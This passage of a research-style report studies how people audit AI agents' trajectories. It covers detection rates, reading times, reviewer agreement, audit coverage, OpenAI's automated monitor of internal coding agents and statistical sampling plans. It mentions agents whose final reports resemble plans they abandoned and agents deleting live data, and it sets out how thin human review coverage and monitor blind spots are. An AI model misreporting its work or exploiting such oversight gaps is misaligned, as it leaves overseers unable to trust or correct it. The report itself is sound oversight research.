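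Some of the developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged the run by the plan the agent had written before it started. This is much quicker than reading the code, and makes sense if agents follow their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. They also found that the more the work departed from the plan, the more closely the agent's final report resembled it. A reviewer may therefore find that the plan and the final report agree, yet learn little about what the agent did. The researchers matched only broad types of action, such as reading or editing, so the result shows a tendency but doesn't measure how often a reviewer would be misled.

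Reviewers still need to check the process to find faults like the one in the billing run, where the product looks fine. The participants mistakenly treated a sensible sequence of steps as proof that the agent had carried out each one properly.

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rarely accepted code without checking it. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, they did more than the compulsory checks, but what they did often couldn't have revealed the defect.

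People failed to fix 43 defects. In 34 of these cases, nobody had produced the evidence needed to see the defect. Six of the 34 had no extra check, 23 had only a generic one, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code, and five had a check that tested a real risk but not the one that mattered. In another five cases, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but failed to recognise it. In the remaining four, the repair failed.

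One task asked for each member's total charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the example again would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should come to zero. To think of that test, the participant needed some idea of how the code might be wrong. The six defects varied greatly in how often people fixed them, although confidence hardly varied:

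| What the agent's code got wrong | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
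| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

Detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across defects, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The same must be true of any single detection rate for agent audits.

Experienced developers also rely on tests. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar tools. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another used two agents on the same task and felt safer when they agreed, though both agents can make the same mistake.

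These interviews show which shortcuts people take, but not how many faults they miss by taking them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all used agents regularly, mostly on small tasks. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked.

A superficial check tends to confirm that the work is finished, which is easier to see than whether it is right. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) scored notebooks that participants had produced with AI help. Notebooks that got only a surface review were 79% complete but 52% valid. Validity was 62% when participants questioned and guided the AI's work during review. Participants chose their own way of working, so the difference may reflect who they were.

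### When the standard moves

Sometimes a reviewer and a researcher disagree about whether there is a fault. The aquarium in the first Microsoft study charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest, and the third only weekend prices. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Another participant received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough".

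People also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what the agent had found. Some added dishes to an order after reading the menu or asked for a different format. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring to follow these changes and counted a default choice as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so they recorded fewer failures than they would have under a stricter rule.

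This makes a detection rate harder to define, because someone has to decide which items are faulty. If one auditor flags the missing recipe and another doesn't, the second may have overlooked it or may not care. A written rule about what counts as a fault would let an audit team tell these cases apart, at least for faults the team foresees. It would also help reviewers keep to the same standard when an agent's result is appealing enough to tempt them to relax it.

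### Feeling thorough and being thorough

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people rate themselves as having checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see them do, such as reading code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

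In the experiment, people took some extra step in 92% of the cases with silent defects but fixed the defect in 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Showing them their results halfway through did not significantly change their confidence in later tasks.

Confidence was an equally poor guide to accuracy in the other studies. With the ordinary Magentic-UI display, participants' average confidence was 3.5 out of 7 when they caught a wrong answer and 3.6 when they missed one. With the new display, they were more confident when they missed a wrong answer (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were about equally confident in their judgements of correct and incorrect assertions, and written explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit. An audit team therefore can't find its misses by asking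 reviewers which verdicts they are unsure of.

Ratings of thoroughness did better, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they fixed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so it doesn't show that doubling the time would find the rest. Finding a defect may also make people feel thorough. Successful participants went longer without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, but eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success.

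Skill in the subject mattered more than experience with AI agents, which showed no association with success. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend is plausible. The less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others, which is a concern for organisations that use agents to let people do work they couldn't do themselves.

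### Does detection fall over a day of reading?

None of these studies measures whether people catch fewer faults over a working day of reading trajectories. The Microsoft sessions lasted an hour, and Zhang and colleagues' sessions were not much longer. *When Help Hurts*, listed in the CHI 2026 map, describes an experiment in which 60 programmers reported rising stress and fatigue over three tasks, partly because of the effort of checking AI-written code. This is closer to the question, but the experiment also took place mostly in a single session, and feeling tired doesn't necessarily mean missing more faults.

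Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got better at detecting defects as they went on, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They made extra checks equally often in both halves, but their later checks were better targeted. By then they had seen their first results and grown used to the format, which could have hidden any effect of fatigue.

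Participants' success at fixing silent defects may also change faster, from one task to the next. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, as research on complacency would suggest. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and which task came where also varied, so this explanation needs testing in a larger experiment.

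Over months, reviewers approve more of what agents produce. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines became about a fifth less frequent between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient generally.

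Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers may also have commented less because the code improved. The agents received updates during those months, and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't tell whether the additional approvals let more faults through.

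## How long does one trajectory take to read, and what fraction can people cover?

The billing run's 100,000 tokens are roughly 75,000 words, by the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. Reading all of them at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, would take 5.2 hours. In half an hour, a reviewer could read about 7,200 words, a tenth of the text, or spend nine seconds on each of the 200 steps.

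A reviewer with half an hour therefore has to choose what to open. They might read the instructions and the final message, skim the list of actions, and closely read only the results that seem odd. They could then notice the deletion at step 140 but miss the settings change at step 61 that made it harmful.

Real trajectories are often this long. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. The runs averaged 65,100 tokens, and one in ten exceeded 152,000. About three-quarters of the text was tool results, mostly web pages and search listings. Skipping the tool results would cut the average reading time from 3.4 hours to about 50 minutes, but in the billing run it would hide the contents of the cleanup script and the number of rows it deleted.

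Reading only the beginning or only the end is no safer. In Liang and colleagues' runs, 46% of the critical errors came in the final third. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that when coding agents working through typed commands failed, the decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the runs.

### Measured reading times

The best figures on reading time come from research projects in which experts read agents' runs and labelled the errors. The agents in the 2025 projects are long out of date, but the projects are still good evidence of how fast people work.

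*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset built from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, three experts had to identify the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. They divided the runs among themselves, discussed the labels they were unsure of, and then checked each other's work. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per run. The runs were short, averaging 22 messages. For one agent system, the researchers used only 30 questions from a larger set because its long logs were so hard to annotate.

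For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with experience in software engineering and debugging mark every error in 148 runs, in which agents either answered questions from the web or repaired software. Annotating a web run took 30 minutes, and a software run took 40. Four 20-minute rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours per run. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two hours as the time to annotate a coding run, but one reader spent only a third of that.

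TRAIL's readers can't have read the raw files in full. The software runs averaged 617,000 tokens, so reading one in 40 minutes would have required a speed of more than 11,000 words a minute. Much of that text is probably repetition, since the record of each call to the model can include everything that came before it.

The runs closest in length to the billing run are in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026). Two professional annotators each read 20 research runs and judged every action and factual claim, about 155 actions and 286 claims per run. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run.

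| Source | Average length | Time per run | Time per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 22 messages | 27 minutes | 74 seconds |
| Deshpande and colleagues, web questions | 8 spans | 30 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues, software repair | 33 spans | 40 minutes | 74 seconds |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | 155 actions | 75–150 minutes | 29–58 seconds |

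A span is one recorded operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. The spans in the web runs were nearly twice as long as those in the software runs, which may explain why each took so much longer to read. At the rates in the other three rows, a run of 200 units would take between 1.6 and 4.1 hours. That range is rough, because messages, spans and actions are different units, and a step in the billing run contains both an action and its result. But it suggests that someone who reads a 200-step run in half an hour is skimming, even compared with people who do this work quickly.

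Reviewers finish sooner when their task is narrower. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 per coding run, but they only had to decide whether errors flagged by a model were real. The researchers didn't ask them to read runs without flags because finding errors themselves would have been harder. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial workflow, looking specifically for hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce.

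Larger projects have mostly stopped relying on unaided reading. Liang and colleagues call it "prohibitively slow", and at 240 words a minute, one person would need about 4,200 hours to read their 1,243 runs. They had Claude propose regions where the error might be, and annotators then confirmed, moved or rejected them. Zhao and colleagues also started from drafts by Claude for their 1,794 runs, which total more than 63,000 steps, but two people then reviewed each complete run.

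The readers of Who&When and of Liang and colleagues' runs knew that each run had failed, so they could work backwards from a wrong answer and stop once they had found the cause. But an auditor usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Most trajectories are sound, and a sound one has no natural place to stop reading before the end.

### How far readers agree

Two careful people who read the same trajectory will usually agree about whether it went wrong, but often not about where.

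In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents operating a computer had completed their tasks. They agreed on 89% to 99% of the runs, depending on the agent. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. Task completion is fairly clear-cut. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), people had to decide whether anything in the run was abnormal, which is closer to an auditor's question, and two of them gave the same answer in 118 of 140 cases (84%). If reviewers agreed at that rate on a queue in which 2% of trajectories were faulty, they would disagree on about eight times as many trajectories as there were faults.

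Locating the error is much harder. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused each of more than a thousand failures. When two of them read the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people read each of 110 coding runs, and for 24 of the runs no two of them picked the same step. The benchmark excludes those 24 runs, so the agreement *TRAJDEBUG* reports for the other 86 is higher than the original agreement across all 110.

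Such disagreements don't always mean somebody missed something. One reader of the billing run might blame the change of settings and another the deletion, and both would have found the fault. Readers also differ over how to classify an error. Three graduate students who classified 50 unsafe runs for *ATBench* (2026) matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time on where the risk came from, but only 67% on how the agent had failed.

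Some projects report better agreement on the details, generally with more help for the readers. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.73 on the critical step, but they had the correct solution and could rerun things to settle doubts. Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, though both of their annotators started from the same draft by Claude, which may have pulled them towards the same answer. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators, who were only judging a model's flags, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, a measure similar to kappa. Other researchers who checked part of TRAIL changed between 5% and 6% of the spans, but agreeing with existing labels is easier than agreeing on a fresh reading.

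A team that wants a second opinion on every trajectory has to pay for two readings, which halves the number it can cover.

### From reading time to coverage

The audited fraction f, the share of trajectories that people read, follows from four numbers. If R reviewers each have H useful hours a year, they have R × H hours between them. If one reading takes t hours, they can finish R × H / t readings, and dividing by the number of trajectories produced, N, gives

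f = (R × H) / (N × t)

If the result is more than 1, the team has time to read everything.

H should count only the hours that people spend reading. A reviewer who reads for four hours on each of 220 working days has 880 reading hours a year, and spends the rest of each day on write-ups, questions to engineers, meetings and breaks. t should be the mean reading time across all runs, including the rare very long ones. Liang and colleagues' runs had a median length of 39,400 tokens but a mean of 65,100, so a team that based its budget on the time taken to read a typical run would need about 65% more hours than it expected.

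Suppose a large developer's agents produce ten million trajectories a year, and ten full-time reviewers spend half an hour on each one they read. In their 8,800 hours, the reviewers can read 17,600 trajectories, or 0.18% of the total. A small company might produce 3,000 trajectories a year and have one engineer who can spare four hours a week for 44 weeks. At the same pace, the engineer can read 352 trajectories in those 176 hours, or about 12% of the total.

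| | Large developer | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.18% | 12% |
| Twice as many reviewers | 0.35% | 23% |
| 50% more useful hours each | 0.26% | 18% |
| Twice as many trajectories | 0.09% | 5.9% |
| 10 minutes per reading | 0.53% | 35% |
| 5.2 hours per reading | 0.02% | 1.1% |

Each change multiplies both teams' coverage by the same factor, but only the small company can realistically reach 100%. It would need 1,500 hours a year, which is less than two full-time reviewers work. The large developer would need about 5,700 reviewers to spend half an hour on every trajectory, and about 570 to do the same for a tenth of them.

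Reading time makes the most difference in the table, and it is also the easiest term for a manager to change. But shorter readings presumably catch fewer faults. If a team picks trajectories at random and has a fixed number of hours, the share of faulty ones it catches (f × s) depends on s / t, the detection rate per hour of reading. If a half-hour reading caught 40% of faults and a ten-minute one caught 20%, a team doing ten-minute readings would find 50% more faults, because it would read three times as many trajectories. If ten-minute readings caught only 10%, half-hour readings would find more. Nobody seems to have measured how detection rates in trajectory audits change with reading time. The effect probably depends on the fault, since a glance may be enough to spot a deleted folder but not a mistake that only becomes apparent in light of something 79 steps earlier.

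Coverage this low also limits what better reviewers can achieve. In the experiments on finished work, people typically caught about half of the faults. If the large developer's ten reviewers matched that rate on trajectories picked at random, they would catch about one faulty trajectory in 1,100. Perfect reviewers would catch only one in 570.

### What a reading costs

Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per run, which works out at $19 to $25 an hour. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, compared the cost of labelling several datasets at an assumed $20 an hour. They put TRAIL at about $38 a run with all its rounds of checking, and Who&When at about $9.20. (They describe the 27 minutes behind the second figure as each annotator's time, but it is the three people's combined time, which is also what the $9.20 assumes.)

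At $20 an hour, half an hour with the billing run costs $10 and a complete reading costs $104. The costs for the two teams would be:

| | Large developer | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour readings within present capacity | $176,000 | $3,520 |
| A half-hour reading of every trajectory | $100 million | $30,000 |
| A complete reading of every trajectory, if all were as long as the billing run | $1.04 billion | $312,000 |

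Annotators' pay underestimates the cost of most audits. The person best able to notice that a settings file points at the live database is probably an engineer who works on that system, and such an engineer costs a company far more than $20 an hour. At $100 an hour, for example, every figure in the table would be five times as large. Auditing would also take the engineer away from other work, and firms that use coding agents are already short of people to review code.

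Automated labelling was much cheaper, even with older models. In MAST, a 2025 study of why teams of agents fail, Ma and colleagues report that a language model labelled runs at an average of $1.80 each. People checked a subset of the runs, but the study doesn't report how long that took. The price also excludes the cost of the model's mistakes and of having someone read whatever it flags.

### How many trajectories reach people at OpenAI

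According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI said in March 2026 that a monitor using its GPT-5.4 Thinking model had screened tens of millions of trajectories from its own staff's coding agents in five months. The monitor reviewed each trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and tool results, within 30 minutes of the session's end and gave anything suspicious a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to members of the company's safety and security teams, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

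"Tens of millions" should mean at least 20 million, so at most about one trajectory in 20,000 (0.005%) led to a moderate alert. That is about a thirty-fifth of the coverage that ten reviewers could achieve in the example above. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is an escalation rate, the share of cases that a monitor sends to people, and the second is an audited fraction. An escalation rate depends on how often agents misbehave, how well the monitor detects it, and where the company sets the alert threshold. If OpenAI had set a lower threshold, people would have received more cases from the same trajectories.

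The share that people read could be higher than one in 20,000. Staff may also have examined lower-severity alerts, for which the article gives no count. Employees also see parts of their own agents' work, and some reported problems through internal channels. OpenAI says the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported.

It could also be lower. Someone can close an alert after looking at a few steps, and many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the system. The article also switches between counting trajectories and counting conversations, and one conversation may not correspond to one trajectory.

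Two full-time reviewers could handle 1,000 alerts over five months at half an hour each, or 500 hours in total. Complete readings, at 5.2 hours each, would take about 14 reviewers. So a company can have people look closely at everything its monitor flags as moderately serious, while they read almost nothing that it doesn't flag. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI shows people only interactions that look problematic, partly to protect employees' privacy. The company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in real use.

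Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's reach, mostly from unusual or local setups, but that could still be nearly 20,000 of the 20 million trajectories, or about twenty times the number of alerts. OpenAI described a more layered system in October 2026, so the March counts may no longer reflect its practice.

Researchers who build test sets can cover far more, because they deal with hundreds or thousands of runs and can choose how many to collect. Even so, they rarely have people read everything twice. *CodeTracer* reports that a second person annotated 15% of its runs, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports the same for 30% of the runs from three agents. Liang and colleagues had only one annotator per run. People who evaluate agents for safety and capability face the same problem with longer runs. The abstract of *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine-learning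 conference ICML, describes their transcripts as "too large for consistent expert review" and proposes software that picks out key decisions and links each to its evidence, so that experts have less to read.

### More runs, and longer ones

The March figure of 20 million trajectories in five months is a rate of 48 million a year, already well above the ten million in the example. Ten reviewers spending half an hour on each trajectory could read 0.04% of that yearly total.

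The growth rate of that number is harder to establish. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms submitted 35.7% more pull requests after adopting coding agents, but this is indirect evidence of growth because it counts finished changes by people and agents together. An agent may need several runs to produce one pull request, and some runs produce none.

There is better evidence that agents are taking on longer tasks. Pisupati and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every seven months, which means it slightly more than triples in a year. If trajectories lengthened at the same rate and reviewers still read the same proportion of each one, the large developer's coverage would fall from 0.18% to 0.05% in a year, even if the number of runs stayed the same. Keeping coverage at 0.18%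 would take 33 reviewers instead of ten, or 66 if the number of runs also doubled.

Trajectories may not grow that fast, because a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily take an agent twice as many steps. The choice of agent can matter more than the task. Liang and colleagues ran eight models with the same tools on questions from the same five test sets. The average failed run contained 7 tool calls with one model and 66 with another, and the average length ranged from 24,000 to 118,000 tokens. Switching models could therefore give a team's reviewers several times as much to read, or much less, even if the agents' tasks stay the same.

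## What can a sample of reviewed trajectories show?

In the coverage example, the small company reads 12% of its trajectories and the large developer reads only 0.18%. But if neither finds a fault, the developer has better evidence that its agents rarely go wrong, because its reviewers have read 17,600 trajectories and the company's engineer has read 352. The share that reviewers read determines what fraction of the faults they catch, but if they choose trajectories at random, how much they learn about the trajectories they didn't read depends on the number they read.

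### The chance of finding at least one fault

A trajectory picked at random is faulty with probability p, and a reviewer who reads a faulty one notices the fault with probability s. One reading therefore finds a fault with probability ps and finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If n readings are independent, they all find nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n, so

chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

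If 1% of the small company's trajectories are faulty and its engineer catches half of the faulty ones they read, the engineer has an 83% chance of catching at least one by reading 352 trajectories.

This formula is an approximation that leaves out the total number of trajectories. Each sound trajectory that reviewers read raises the share of faulty ones among those left, but the effect is tiny unless they read much of the total. If 1% of trajectories are faulty and reviewers who never miss a fault read 300, their chance of finding at least one faulty trajectory is 95.1% when there are ten million in total, 95.8% when there are 3,000, and 98.5% when there are 600.

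Statisticians usually ignore the correction when the sample is no more than a tenth of the whole (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025, *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*). Financial auditors follow the same principle. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, states in *AS 2315* that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

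### When reviewers find nothing

A team that finds no faults will want to know how high the fault rate could still be. Suppose its reviewers are perfect, so that s = 1. The usual approach is to look for the fault rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, a team with perfect reviewers can be 95% confident that p is below 1%.

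The 95% describes how often the method works. If p were above 1%, fewer than one team in twenty would get 300 clean readings. The 95% is not the probability that p is below 1%, which would also depend on what the team knew about the agent beforehand.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

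The surgeon would normally notice if the patient had the complication, but a reviewer can easily miss a fault. The formula then contains ps where it had p, and the limit becomes

p < 3 / (ns)

Reading n trajectories at detection rate s gives about as much evidence as reading n × s of them perfectly. The lowest detection rate in the table below is 13.6%, for Anthropic's testers, who were approving commands during other work. An auditor should do better, but at that rate a clean result from 100 trajectories gives only about as much evidence as one from 14 perfect readings.

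| Detection rate (s) | Limit on p after 300 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a 1% limit | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 | 60,000 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 2,200 | 221,000 |

The correction is only as accurate as the team's value for s, which can't be worked out from ordinary review results but can be estimated by planting known faults in the queue. A single value may also hide large differences between kinds of fault. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed one silent defect 8% of the time and another 75%. At those rates, 300 clean reviews would set an upper bound of 12.5% of trajectories for the first kind and 1.3% for the second.

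The limit rises if reviewers find a fault. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one fault in the sample and 6.3 with two. If reviewers make no mistakes, one fault in 300 readings is therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to 1.6%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose a company runs ten kinds of agent equally often, and perfect reviewers find nothing in 300 trajectories from each. The limit for each kind is 1%, so averaging the ten limits gives 1% for the company. But the overall rate could be that high only if all ten samples were flukes at once. Treating the samples as one sample of 3,000 gives a limit of 0.1%.

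### Rare faults and tired reviewers

Suppose an agent deletes live customer data once in every 10,000 runs, and reviewers notice half of these deletions. A reviewer reading one run then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding a deletion. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a team must read about 60,000 runs, which takes 30,000 hours at half an hour each. If each person reads for 880 hours a year, that is a year's work for 34 reviewers. It would cost $600,000 at an annotator's $20 an hour, or $3 million at an engineer's $100.

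The large developer's ten million trajectories would include about 1,000 of these deletions. Its ten reviewers would have a 59% chance of finding at least one of them in a year.

The number of readings needed is inversely proportional to the detection rate, s, so any loss of attention means more readings. If the detection rate falls from 50% to 40%, the number of readings rises from 60,000 to 75,000, which adds 7,500 hours. The radiologists who missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic would need about a quarter more cases in the clinic to get equally strong evidence. If the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers were entirely due to fatigue, they would need 3.4 times as many late prompts as early ones to have the same chance of a find.

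When a reviewer's attention varies during the day, the limit depends on the sum of the detection rates for all the readings. Suppose a reviewer reads eight trajectories a day, and the detection rate falls steadily from 60% on the first to 40% on the last. The day's work is equivalent to four perfect readings. A team that measured the detection rate only on the first trajectory of each day would count it as 4.8. After 300 clean readings, the team would report a limit of 1.7% when the correct figure was 2%.

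Confirming that an agent has improved also takes many readings. If the fault rate halves, a team needs twice as many readings on average to find a fault, even if its reviewers stay just as good at spotting them. The prevalence effect will probably increase that number further.

### False alarms

An agent looks better than it is when reviewers miss faults, and worse when they raise false alarms. The share of trajectories that reviewers flag, which Maisano and colleagues call the apparent defect rate, is ps + (1 − p)F, where p is the true fault rate, s is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The same formula gives the share of approval prompts that users refuse. The reviewers in the opening example, with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged 6.1% of trajectories, about three times the true fault rate of 2%. At those detection and false-alarm rates, false alarms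 outnumber misses whenever the true fault rate is below 11%.

A team that knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover p:

p = (flagged share − F) / (s − F)

This gives (6.1% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 2%, which is correct. But when faults are rare, the estimate is sensitive to errors in F, because most of the flagged share is false alarms and subtracting them leaves little. The team would estimate a fault rate of 3.8% if it thought F was 4%, and 0.2% if it thought F was 6%.

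Investigating each flag is more reliable. Here investigators would examine 61 trajectories, confirm 12 faults and dismiss the rest. Dividing 12 by 600, the number of perfect readings the sample is equivalent to, again gives 2%, without needing F. Chance still leaves a wide range, from about 1.0% to 3.5%, and the estimate will be too low if investigators dismiss real faults. The rule of three also requires investigating each flag. With a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers would almost always flag at least one of 300 sound trajectories, so a "clean" sample has to mean one in which investigators confirmed no faults.

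### Sampling in factories

Manufacturers also had more items to check than people could inspect, so they used acceptance sampling. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch, or lot, and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the American standards institute NIST, the US military first applied the method to bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have used them all up.

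*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains the plans that the Bell telephone system used to inspect its equipment. Each plan sets a sample size and an allowable number of defects. If the sample contains more defects than that, inspectors check the rest of the lot and correct or replace every defective piece. The buyer chooses the highest defect rate it will tolerate in a lot. In these tables, a lot at that rate has a 10% chance of acceptance, called the consumer's risk.

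Many combinations of sample size and allowable defects give the same protection. Dodge and Romig looked for the one that needed the least inspection overall. For lots of 1,000 pieces, with a tolerance of 3% and a usual defect rate of 0.45%, their options included these:

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Lots needing full inspection | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
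| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan with the smallest sample allows no defects, so it sends more than a quarter of ordinary lots to full inspection and requires more total review than the best plan. An audit team could treat each thousand runs of an agent as a lot. At half an hour per trajectory, the best plan would take about 103 hours per lot, compared with 500 hours to read everything.

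However, Dodge and Romig's theory assumes that inspection "never overlooks a defect". If reviewers catch only half of the faults, a lot with 3% faulty trajectories looks like one with 1.5%, and the chance that the best plan accepts it rises from one in ten to just over half. Full inspection of a rejected lot would also leave faults in it, since reviewers would miss half of the remaining ones.

Later standards kept this assumption for a long time. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the main international standard back to MIL-STD 105, an American military standard. Maisano and colleagues say that both families of standards traditionally assume perfect inspection, although researchers have long known that errors make a plan accept more bad lots and reject more good ones. A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on designing such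 plans also leaves out inspection error. But the latest edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), has a clause on inspection errors.

The ISO standard also has switching rules, under which inspectors tighten their checks when quality falls and relax them when it stays good. The new edition also lets them skip some lots. These rules could be dangerous for agent audits without a separate measure of s, because tired reviewers report fewer faults, and the rules would then reduce the number of trajectories they read.

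Using several inspectors can help, but not always. Maisano and colleagues calculated the effect of having five hypothetical inspectors examine the same luxury garments and decide by majority vote. The plan performed almost as well as it would have without inspection errors, unless error rates were very high. But a majority vote reduces misses only if each inspector catches more than half of the defects. If three reviewers each independently catch 40% of faulty trajectories, a majority vote will catch only about 35%.

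If two reviewers each detect 40% of faulty trajectories and their misses are independent, letting either one flag a trajectory raises detection to 64%. For estimating a fault rate, though, they would do better to read different trajectories. Two separate readings give as much information as 0.8 of a perfect reading, compared with 0.64 when both review the same trajectory. Maisano and colleagues warn that inspectors may tend to miss the same defects, in which case a second reading of the same trajectory would add even less.

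### Stopping early

A fixed sample size can waste effort. If the first ten of 300 sampled trajectories contain four serious faults, few teams would need to read the other 290 before acting. Dodge and Romig's double sampling takes a second sample only when the first is inconclusive. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide after every item whether to stop. Such sequential plans often need the smallest samples on average, according to Maisano and colleagues.

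Wald's method compares two possible fault rates. Suppose a team would accept an agent with a fault rate of 0.5% and halt one with a rate of 3%, and wants at most about a 5% chance of either mistake. It keeps a running score of how much better the 3% rate explains the results so far. The score starts at 1. Each fault found multiplies it by 6, because faults are six times as common at the higher rate. Each clean reading multiplies it by

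(1 − 0.03s) / (1 − 0.005s)

The team halts the agent if the score reaches 19 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/19. Two faults found early are enough to halt it, since each multiplies the score by 6 and 6 × 6 is 36.

A reported fault is equally strong evidence against the agent however good the reviewers are, but a clean reading is weaker evidence in its favor when reviewers miss more faults. If they find no faults, reviewers who catch every fault can accept the agent after 116 readings, while reviewers who catch half need 234. If the less accurate reviewers also stopped at 116, they would have at least a 17% chance of accepting an agent with a 3% fault rate, instead of the 5% they intended.

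### Sampling in financial audits

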